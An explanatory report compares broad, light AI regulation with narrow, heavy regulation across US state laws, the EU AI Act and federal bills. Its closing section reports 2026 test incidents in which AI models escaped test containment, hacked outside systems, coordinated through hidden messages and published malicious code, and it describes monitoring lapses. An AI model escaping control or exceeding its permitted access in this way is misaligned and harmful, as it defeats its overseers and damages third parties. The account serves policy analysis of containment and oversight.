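# Broad, light regulation or narrow, heavy regulation for AI safety

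## What do broad, light regulation and narrow, heavy regulation mean for AI?

Governments that want to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer must decide whom to regulate and how strictly. Under broad, light regulation, everyone who builds or uses AI has small duties, such as telling a customer that software helped to judge a loan application. Under narrow, heavy regulation, the few companies that develop the most capable systems have demanding duties, such as outside audits or liability for disasters. Lawmakers have tried both, as well as many mixtures of the two. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

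### The AI supply chain

An AI product reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and a few companies dominate the early stages. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips, with a market share that Curl and Rozenshtein put at 80 to 95 percent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips. The leading chip factories depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centers with these chips and rent out the computing power.

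Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use that computing power to train models. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, known as weights, until the output becomes useful. Frontier developers train models at or near the highest current capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten of them in the United States. Deployers apply models to particular tasks. For example, a bank uses one to screen loan applications, or a start-up sells a tutoring service that runs on another company's model. Users type the questions and act on the answers. A single company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computers, trains models and offers its own chatbot.

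Upstream regulation targets a few suppliers early in the supply chain in order to affect everyone who depends on them. The United States does this when it restricts exports of advanced chips. This approach is blunt, because a chip works equally well for weapons research and climate modeling, and a limit on chips holds back both. Curl and Rozenshtein use "upstream" only for suppliers of chips, cloud computing and data, but the term is relative. A model developer is upstream of every firm that builds on its model, and most of the dispute between narrow and broad regulation is about developers and these firms.

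### Breadth and intensity

A rule's breadth is the number of actors or activities it covers, and its intensity is how much it requires of each actor. Legislators can set the two separately and have done so, although people often assume that a rule covering few firms must be strict and a rule covering many must be mild.

| | Light duties | Heavy duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad coverage** | Colorado SB 26-189 (enacted 2026): organizations of any size must give notice when AI influences decisions on matters such as loans and jobs, and explain unfavorable results | Texas HB 1709 (proposed 2025): developers, distributors and all but small business users would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments |
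| **Narrow coverage** | California SB 53 (enacted 2025): the largest frontier developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents | California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024): frontier developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophes, or face damages |

The history of SB 53 shows why the distinction is useful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists how amendments "narrowed" it. Some amendments reduced the bill's breadth by raising the annual revenue that makes a company a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. Others reduced its intensity without changing the number of companies covered, by dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

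A law's breadth depends on who must comply and which uses of AI it covers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares Colorado's law with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, both of which take effect on January 1, 2027. A company is exempt from California's rules if it has less than about $28 million in revenue, handles the personal data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado's law has no size exemption and also covers nonprofits. California's rules apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment, whereas Colorado's law also applies where the output helps a person decide, provided its influence is more than trivial.

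A loose definition of the regulated activity can make a rule far broader than its drafters may have meant. Texas's HB 1709 would have covered any decision with a material effect on access to employment, banking, education and similar goods. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a social media algorithm "decides" who sees a job advertisement, so an employer who posted one might have needed an impact assessment. A court might well have rejected that reading, but the employer would still have had to worry about it.

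Ball and Ramakrishnan place disclosure at the light end of a scale of regulatory intensity. At the heavy end is the regime for nuclear power plants, which includes operating licenses, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. Compulsory risk protocols, a chief risk officer who answers to the board, and independent auditors fall in between. Illinois has moved some way along this scale with SB 315, which requires yearly third-party audits of frontier models' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, as WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

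"Light" is a relative term, and those who must comply may dispute it. Colorado's law looks light compared with the one it replaced in May 2026, which never took effect and would have required risk management programs and impact assessments. But banks must still disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calls some of the state's draft rules "operationally infeasible" in Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

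### What a rule can attach to

A rule's trigger is the fact that makes it apply to someone. In AI law, the trigger is usually a feature of a model, of a use or of a company.

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. The Texas and Colorado measures apply to uses of AI. Colorado's law covers a language model when a landlord uses it to rank tenants, but not when the landlord uses it to draft a birthday card. An entity-based trigger applies to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

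Legislators can combine different thresholds for regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarizes the European Union's AI Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. SB 53 sets thresholds for both the model and the company. A developer whose model is trained with more than 10^26 operations has basic reporting duties, and most of the remaining duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in revenue.

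What brings a developer under a law does not determine what the law requires of it. A developer comes under SB 53 because of a model, but a large developer must then describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier regulation should concentrate on this wider view of the company. Inspecting a single model would not reveal the danger from a spy who steals a training method or an employee who sabotages a safety system. They concede that their proposed rule, which covers the biggest spenders, will miss firms well behind the frontier if dangerous capabilities spread to them.

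Use-based rules tend to be broad, because almost anyone can put AI to a given use. Rules that apply only to models or companies above a threshold tend to be narrow, but only while few models or companies exceed it.

### FLOP and compute thresholds

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a rough measure of how much computing went into it. Each operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

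The figure in both Californian measures, 10^26, is a one with 26 zeros after it. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second. It would need about 3,200 years to do that much arithmetic. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. The threshold counts the total and not the speed, though the two are easy to confuse because engineers rate chips in operations per second. (Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves slip into "per second" when they describe SB 1047.)

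Regulators like the measure because it is a number and developers can estimate it before training begins. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they occupy thousands of chips in power-hungry data centers, some of which are visible in satellite images, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. Still, someone has to decide which operations count. The text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, counts those in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

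Legislators are worried about dangerous capability and use computation as a proxy for it. The proxy can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. A fixed threshold can also cover models that aren't dangerous, and this happens more often as computing gets cheaper and more developers cross it. A narrow rule then becomes broader without legislators voting to change it. The $100 million cost condition in SB 1047 was meant to prevent this.

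### Fixed and variable compliance costs

A fixed compliance cost does not grow with the size of the firm. For example, any firm under a new law has to find out what the law requires, and probably pay a lawyer to confirm it. Variable costs rise with activity. If a lender has to explain each refusal, it will have about twice as many explanations to give when it refuses twice as many applicants.

A firm that makes q decisions a year under a rule with a fixed cost of F and a variable cost of v per decision pays F + vq in total, or F/q + v per decision. If F is $9,000 and v is $1, a firm that makes 1,000 decisions pays $10 for each, and a firm that makes a million pays about $1.01. The rule therefore costs the small firm roughly ten times as much per decision. Curl and Rozenshtein see the same danger among model developers, where extensive testing requirements could concentrate the market in the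 hands of companies that absorb the cost more easily. A narrow rule can exempt small firms, but a broad rule covers them and so has to keep F low, which limits what it can require.

Few real figures are available on what regulation costs businesses. Crenshaw complained in October 2026 that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost them, though the rules were due to take effect in less than three months.

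### Equal totals, unequal effects

Suppose a government is willing to impose $100 million a year in compliance costs. It could regulate narrowly and heavily, requiring $20 million of work from each of 5 developers, or broadly and lightly, requiring $10,000 of work from each of 10,000 deployers. The total cost is the same, so total cost alone is no reason to prefer either.

The total spent doesn't measure safety. Twenty million dollars pays for a substantial testing team, whose fixes to a model may benefit every product that runs on it, while ten thousand dollars pays for some legal advice and a set of notices. But if harm arises because one lender feeds bad data into a sound model, the developer's testers will probably never see the problem, and the lender might catch it cheaply.

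It also leaves out changes in behavior. If 1,000 of the deployers each gain only $6,000 a year from AI after paying for it, they will stop using it rather than pay $10,000 to comply. Compliance spending then falls to $90 million, which makes the rule look cheaper, but that figure leaves out the $6 million in lost benefits. One of the 5 developers might also keep its next model just under the threshold, or pass the $20 million on to the deployers who are its customers.

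Broad regulation can also cost more to enforce. If a thorough yearly review costs the regulator $1 million per developer, reviewing all five costs $5 million. At $2,000 per deployer, reviewing all 10,000 costs $20 million. A regulator with $1 million to spend on deployers could review only 500, so each deployer would know it had a one in twenty chance of being reviewed. Such low odds would weaken deterrence because, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe, the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. Colorado's attorney general has already announced a focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organizations adjust to the new law.

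### Five tests

A fair comparison of the two approaches therefore has to look at harm prevented, distortion, avoidance, innovation and enforceability.

Harm prevented means the injuries and losses that would have happened without the rule. It depends on whether the people bound by the rule can stop the harm, so even a cheap rule prevents little harm if it binds the wrong people. Distortion is the value lost when people abandon or change useful activity because of the rule, as the 1,000 deployers did. Avoidance means that the risky activity continues outside the rule's reach because a company stays below a threshold, splits into smaller companies or moves abroad. The public then bears the cost of the rule while still facing much of the danger.

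Both approaches could suppress innovation. The heavy duties of narrow regulation might slow work on the most advanced AI, and the paperwork of broad regulation might discourage the many small experiments through which a new technology spreads. These losses are hard to measure because no one reports the products and firms that were never created.

Curl and Rozenshtein judge a rule's enforceability by asking whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to act, and whether the penalties are large enough to deter violations. They warn that a rule failing these tests may be worse than no rule, because it burdens the firms that obey it while others ignore it.

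## Which AI laws and proposals follow each approach?

Lawmakers have mostly used narrow laws to prevent catastrophes and broad laws to prevent unfair treatment. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers because a very capable model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might escape its developer's control. Colorado and the California privacy regulator have written rules for software that helps decide whether people get loans, jobs or homes, which almost any business might use. The European Union's AI Act does both.

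### Narrow laws for frontier developers

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
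| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Publish and follow a safety framework; file disclosures with the state; report serious incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
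| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained on more than 10^25 operations, and of smaller models that officials designate | Evaluate the model; reduce its risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first US law on frontier AI safety, on September 29, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to reduce the risk. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers normally have 15 days to report a serious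 incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. These details come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but does not set a minimum level of safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind this design. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them choose their safeguards and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better rules later. The report also lists questions that California still has to settle, including how detailed a framework must be, which matters because a company can easily comply with a vague one.

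New York ended up with nearly the same law as California by weakening a stronger one. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The first version of the bill had required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but CSIS found neither provision in the signed text.

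New York's law gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad authority to write rules for frontier developers. Through those rules, the law could become heavier than California's without another vote by the legislature.

Illinois's law uses California's definitions and thresholds and restores the audits that California and New York had dropped. Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. The law also stops Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI themselves, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

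These three laws may have effects well beyond their states. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard. If the center is right, Illinois's audits will in practice cover most American frontier development.

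The European duties cover more models than any of these. The EU threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of the American one, and the European AI Office can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26. Companies seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so the true numbers are probably higher. In the EU, developers of less capable general-purpose models only have to document them and adopt a copyright policy.

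The AI Act states its four duties for the most capable models in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Developers who sign the code agree to outside evaluations but can skip them if a model resembles one already judged safe or if they cannot find qualified evaluators. The code also covers risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Its deadlines for reporting incidents run from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health or property.

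### Are the state laws light as well as narrow?

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have been a heavier law than SB 53. It would have applied to much the same companies, but required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down a model completely. CSIS describes this "kill switch" as one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the later state bills it compared includes one. SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers.

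Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether a developer's precautions were reasonable, while SB 53 mainly requires the developer to publish its precautions and follow them. A developer that faithfully followed a poor plan might have violated SB 1047 but would probably comply with SB 53.

The penalties differ too. For a violation that led to serious harm, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. On a model that cost $1 billion to train, a first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The European fines are also much larger. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue could owe $300 million under the AI Act, while a single $1 million fine in California would take 0.01 percent of its revenue. (Several violations would bring several fines, so the total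 could be higher.)

In his veto message, Newsom objected to both the breadth and the intensity of SB 1047. He wrote that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that smaller models could be "equally or even more dangerous" (quoted in the Kiowa County Press). The law he signed a year later also applies only to very large models, so it did not address his concern about smaller ones. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in that it requires less. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same shift in several states, where later bills put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

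The California and New York laws are both narrow and light. The Illinois law is partly an exception, because it requires an outsider to check whether a company is complying. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. This fits CSIS's conclusion that the state bills that became law were modest and close to what companies already did, while the heaviest ones failed. Their support doesn't prove that the law is weak, since a careful company may want its less careful rivals to face the same rules.

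People who agree that these laws are light disagree about whether that is a problem. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In a letter to the Senate that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that after a summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards.

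### Broad laws on the uses of AI

The largest broad law is the part of the EU AI Act that covers high-risk uses. These uses include hiring, grading students, deciding who gets credit, controlling borders and running critical infrastructure. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices also counts as high-risk.

A company that develops such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also confirm that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The company can do this check itself for most of the listed uses. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this reliance on the manufacturer's own declaration with American proposals to require outside assessment. Deployers also have duties. For example, a bank that uses a credit-scoring system must follow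 the developer's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs and assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

These duties are broad but not light. A start-up with five employees that sells hiring software has the same basic duties as a multinational. The Act makes some allowances for small firms, such as simpler documentation. It also caps their fines at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is lower, while the cap for large companies is whichever is higher.

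Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the nearest American equivalent. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or effects from an AI system. Deployers also had to run a risk management program and assess each high-risk system at least once a year. Violations counted as unfair trade practices, which Colorado law punishes with fines of up to $20,000 each.

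The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the risk programs and yearly assessments but still requires notice, explanation and correction. The new law is mostly lighter rather than narrower, though it is often described as narrower. SB 24-205 excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its risk programs and assessments, whereas SB 26-189 has no exemption for small organizations. A dental practice with ten employees that uses AI to screen job applicants must therefore give the notices, as a large hospital must.

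The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions are similar in intensity but leave out most small businesses. From January 1, 2027, a covered business must tell people before it uses automated technology to make a significant decision about them, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It must also explain the technology's role if they ask. In many cases people can opt out, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human with the power to change the decision.

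Fines under these regulations start at about $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, and are about three times as high for intentional violations. They can add up because broad rules govern decisions that businesses make in large numbers. If the agency treated 1,000 job applicants as 1,000 violations, the employer could owe $2.5 million.

Texas considered a broad, heavy law, HB 1709, but passed a much lighter one. HB 1709 never reached a vote in the full Texas House, and its sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, replaced it with HB 149, which took effect on January 1, 2026. HB 149 still applies to almost anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas. For private companies, though, it mainly prohibits deliberate wrongs, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate illegally, and it requires little paperwork from companies with no such intention.

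### Why the EU and Colorado retreated

European lawmakers postponed the broad part of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk AI, but kept the narrow part, the duties for general-purpose models, on schedule. An omnibus, a law that amends several others at once, moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also extended some concessions for smaller firms, such as simpler documentation, to companies with up to about 750 employees.

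The European Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025 and said that companies could not reasonably comply yet. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers would follow to meet the requirements, and some national governments had not chosen the authorities that would enforce those requirements. The Commission also presented the omnibus as part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive.

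When Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, he said he was concerned about its complicated compliance rules and their effect on innovation, and he urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. He also objected that companies could be liable for discriminatory results they had not intended. Legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025, so they postponed the start date from February to June 2026. They then replaced the law the month before it was due to take effect.

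In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump singled out the Colorado law, arguing that it might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. According to CSIS, the order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

Both retreats show that broad, heavy duties are hard to put into practice. They don't show that such duties fail to prevent harm, because neither set took effect. A broad law needs thousands of organizations to be ready, along with the standards and authorities they depend on. Narrow laws cover only a few large companies, many of which had written safety frameworks before any law required them.

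### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. An executive order in June created only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. The main federal bills and drafts cover few companies but would mostly require more of them than state laws do.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction. Its rules for frontier AI include compulsory assessment by an independent third party. Much of the draft covers other matters, such as workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes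 the frontier rules as the most important part for many developers and deployers.

In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would cover only frontier models. It would divide developers into three tiers, and each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it. The thresholds and duties here come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill.

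| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
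| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Hire a licensed outside organization to judge continuously whether the safeguards are adequate |

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts what a company and its affiliates spent on training, security and evaluation over the previous 36 months. Because the middle tier has a low revenue requirement, a well-funded laboratory with few customers could be a large developer under the federal bill, though it would fall below the $500 million threshold in the state laws.

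The FRONTIER Act would be heavier than the state laws. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by following a weak plan it wrote itself. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

Illinois's auditors check compliance with the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the outside organizations that assess the largest developers would have the more ambitious task of judging whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This standard may be very hard to apply. An assessor might have to weigh likely advances in medicine against a small chance of mass deaths, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

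The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Disobeying an order could bring fines of $10 million per violation per day.

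The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committees on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised to release the full text later, according to the Targeted News Service.

Senate negotiators have discussed a similar bill, according to a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people with knowledge of the talks (summarized in Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This resembles the central duty of SB 1047. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

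The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should test the models. The Democratic negotiator, Amy Klobuchar, wanted developers to work with government experts. Later that month, she and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of a new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

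Anthropic has made two proposals. One, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework of 2025, was a short set of recommendations for legislators, mainly to require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS classes it among the lightest approaches in its comparison and was surprised that it did not require developers to protect model weights from theft.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 went further, but it still drew heavy criticism after Politico published a leaked draft in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the FRONTIER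 Act, the secretary could stop the model first, and the company would then have to contest the order. If a danger is imminent, having to go to court first could keep the government from acting in time, but it would also better protect companies from a mistaken or political order.

Critics also objected to the draft's rules for outside evaluators. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and the developers they evaluate could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require a license for the organizations that assess the largest developers.

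### Preemption as part of the bargain

Several of these proposals would impose stronger federal duties on AI companies and, in return, preempt (displace) state laws on the same matters, so that developers would have one set of rules to follow. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a simpler measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The 2026 proposals preempt fewer state laws than the moratorium would have, and replace them with federal duties.

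The draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that this could displace all three state frontier AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in the areas the Act covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state laws targeted. State attorneys general could still choose to receive incident reports and help enforce the federal law. Anthropic's draft would preempt state laws on the same subjects, but the company has told lawmakers that its wording was "not precise enough" and that it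 will revise it. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it is unclear how many without a text.

Preemption of this sort would do little for most businesses that complain about conflicting state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine found that the three frontier laws share the same core template, although Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". Laws on the uses of AI differ much more. For example, a lender that operates in Colorado and California faces different definitions of an automated decision and different exemptions. The FRONTIER Act would replace the narrow frontier laws but leave these broader laws in place, because it expressly preserves state rules on how people deploy and use AI.

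The states' loss from preemption would depend on how strong the federal law turned out to be. The FRONTIER Act's duties are generally heavier than those it would displace, so it would remove little protection at first. But states could not add to those duties later if Congress failed to keep up with the technology or if federal officials enforced the law weakly. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies urged the Senate to set a strong minimum and let states go beyond it.

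Another House proposal follows that advice. On November 19, 2026, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections, and Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its sponsors were still asking for comments on the text. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters of any bill that has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, would have to introduce it again.

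## Which AI harms can developers prevent, and which depend on the user?

Frontier laws put their duties on developers, while laws on automated decisions put most of theirs on deployers. Each choice suits different harms. Developers are best placed to prevent harms that arise before a model has any customers, or that come from a fault in the model. Deployers are better placed when the harm depends on a decision about a particular person. Responsibility for deliberate misuse is harder to assign, because the people best able to stop it may be neither developers nor deployers.

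### Dangers that arise before release

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any dangerous tendencies in a model to emerge during training, which is also when they are hardest to measure. The developer then tests the model and may use it internally before selling it, so a rule that covers only deployers does not apply to anyone at this stage.

Even after release, most deployers can do little about a fault in the model. A company that rents access to a model has no record of its training and usually can't change its weights. It can check the model's answers or stop using it, but thousands of deployers would each have to notice a fault that the developer could correct once.

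### The 2026 test incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, pointed out that the first three companies' incidents all happened during internal evaluations, not while customers were using the models.

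OpenAI's incident was the most serious. In July, models under test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was running many copies of the models at once on tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Copies that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere and left messages for one another in a shared software store. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

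OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw one copy using the messages and other copies reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its own training was part of the cause. During one training run, models had increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools failed, and the process had sometimes rewarded them for it.

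The choice of tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks the copies discussed in their messages were among those 198. A customer could not have removed the impossible tasks, corrected the rewards or read the logs.

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly and left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents after a review of 141,006 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and fifteen real systems installed and ran it within about an hour.

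A configuration error also caused Meta's incident, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Google told reporters that the model stopped each time it identified the company as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Irregular, an outside testing firm that worked on the Anthropic, Meta and Google exercises, said the same issue had affected several laboratories.

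### Who could have prevented the break-ins?

Developers and their testing partner could have prevented most of these break-ins with little effort. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could, for example, have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs while the models worked. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Its released models also have filters that would have blocked the attacks, but the company had left them off to measure what the models could do, so the danger was greater during testing than in customers' use.

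Better security by the victims would have stopped some of the attacks. Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. Gemini guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. But Hugging Face also faced attacks on flaws that its staff had no reason to know about. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

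Developers cannot always recognize a dangerous model. Anthropic found no sign of behavior this serious in its audits before release. When the company later recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A law that required only testing might therefore have failed to prevent the harm, which happened during the tests. A requirement to isolate the test environment would have worked better. In an August letter about the incidents, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on containment as well as testing and disclosure.

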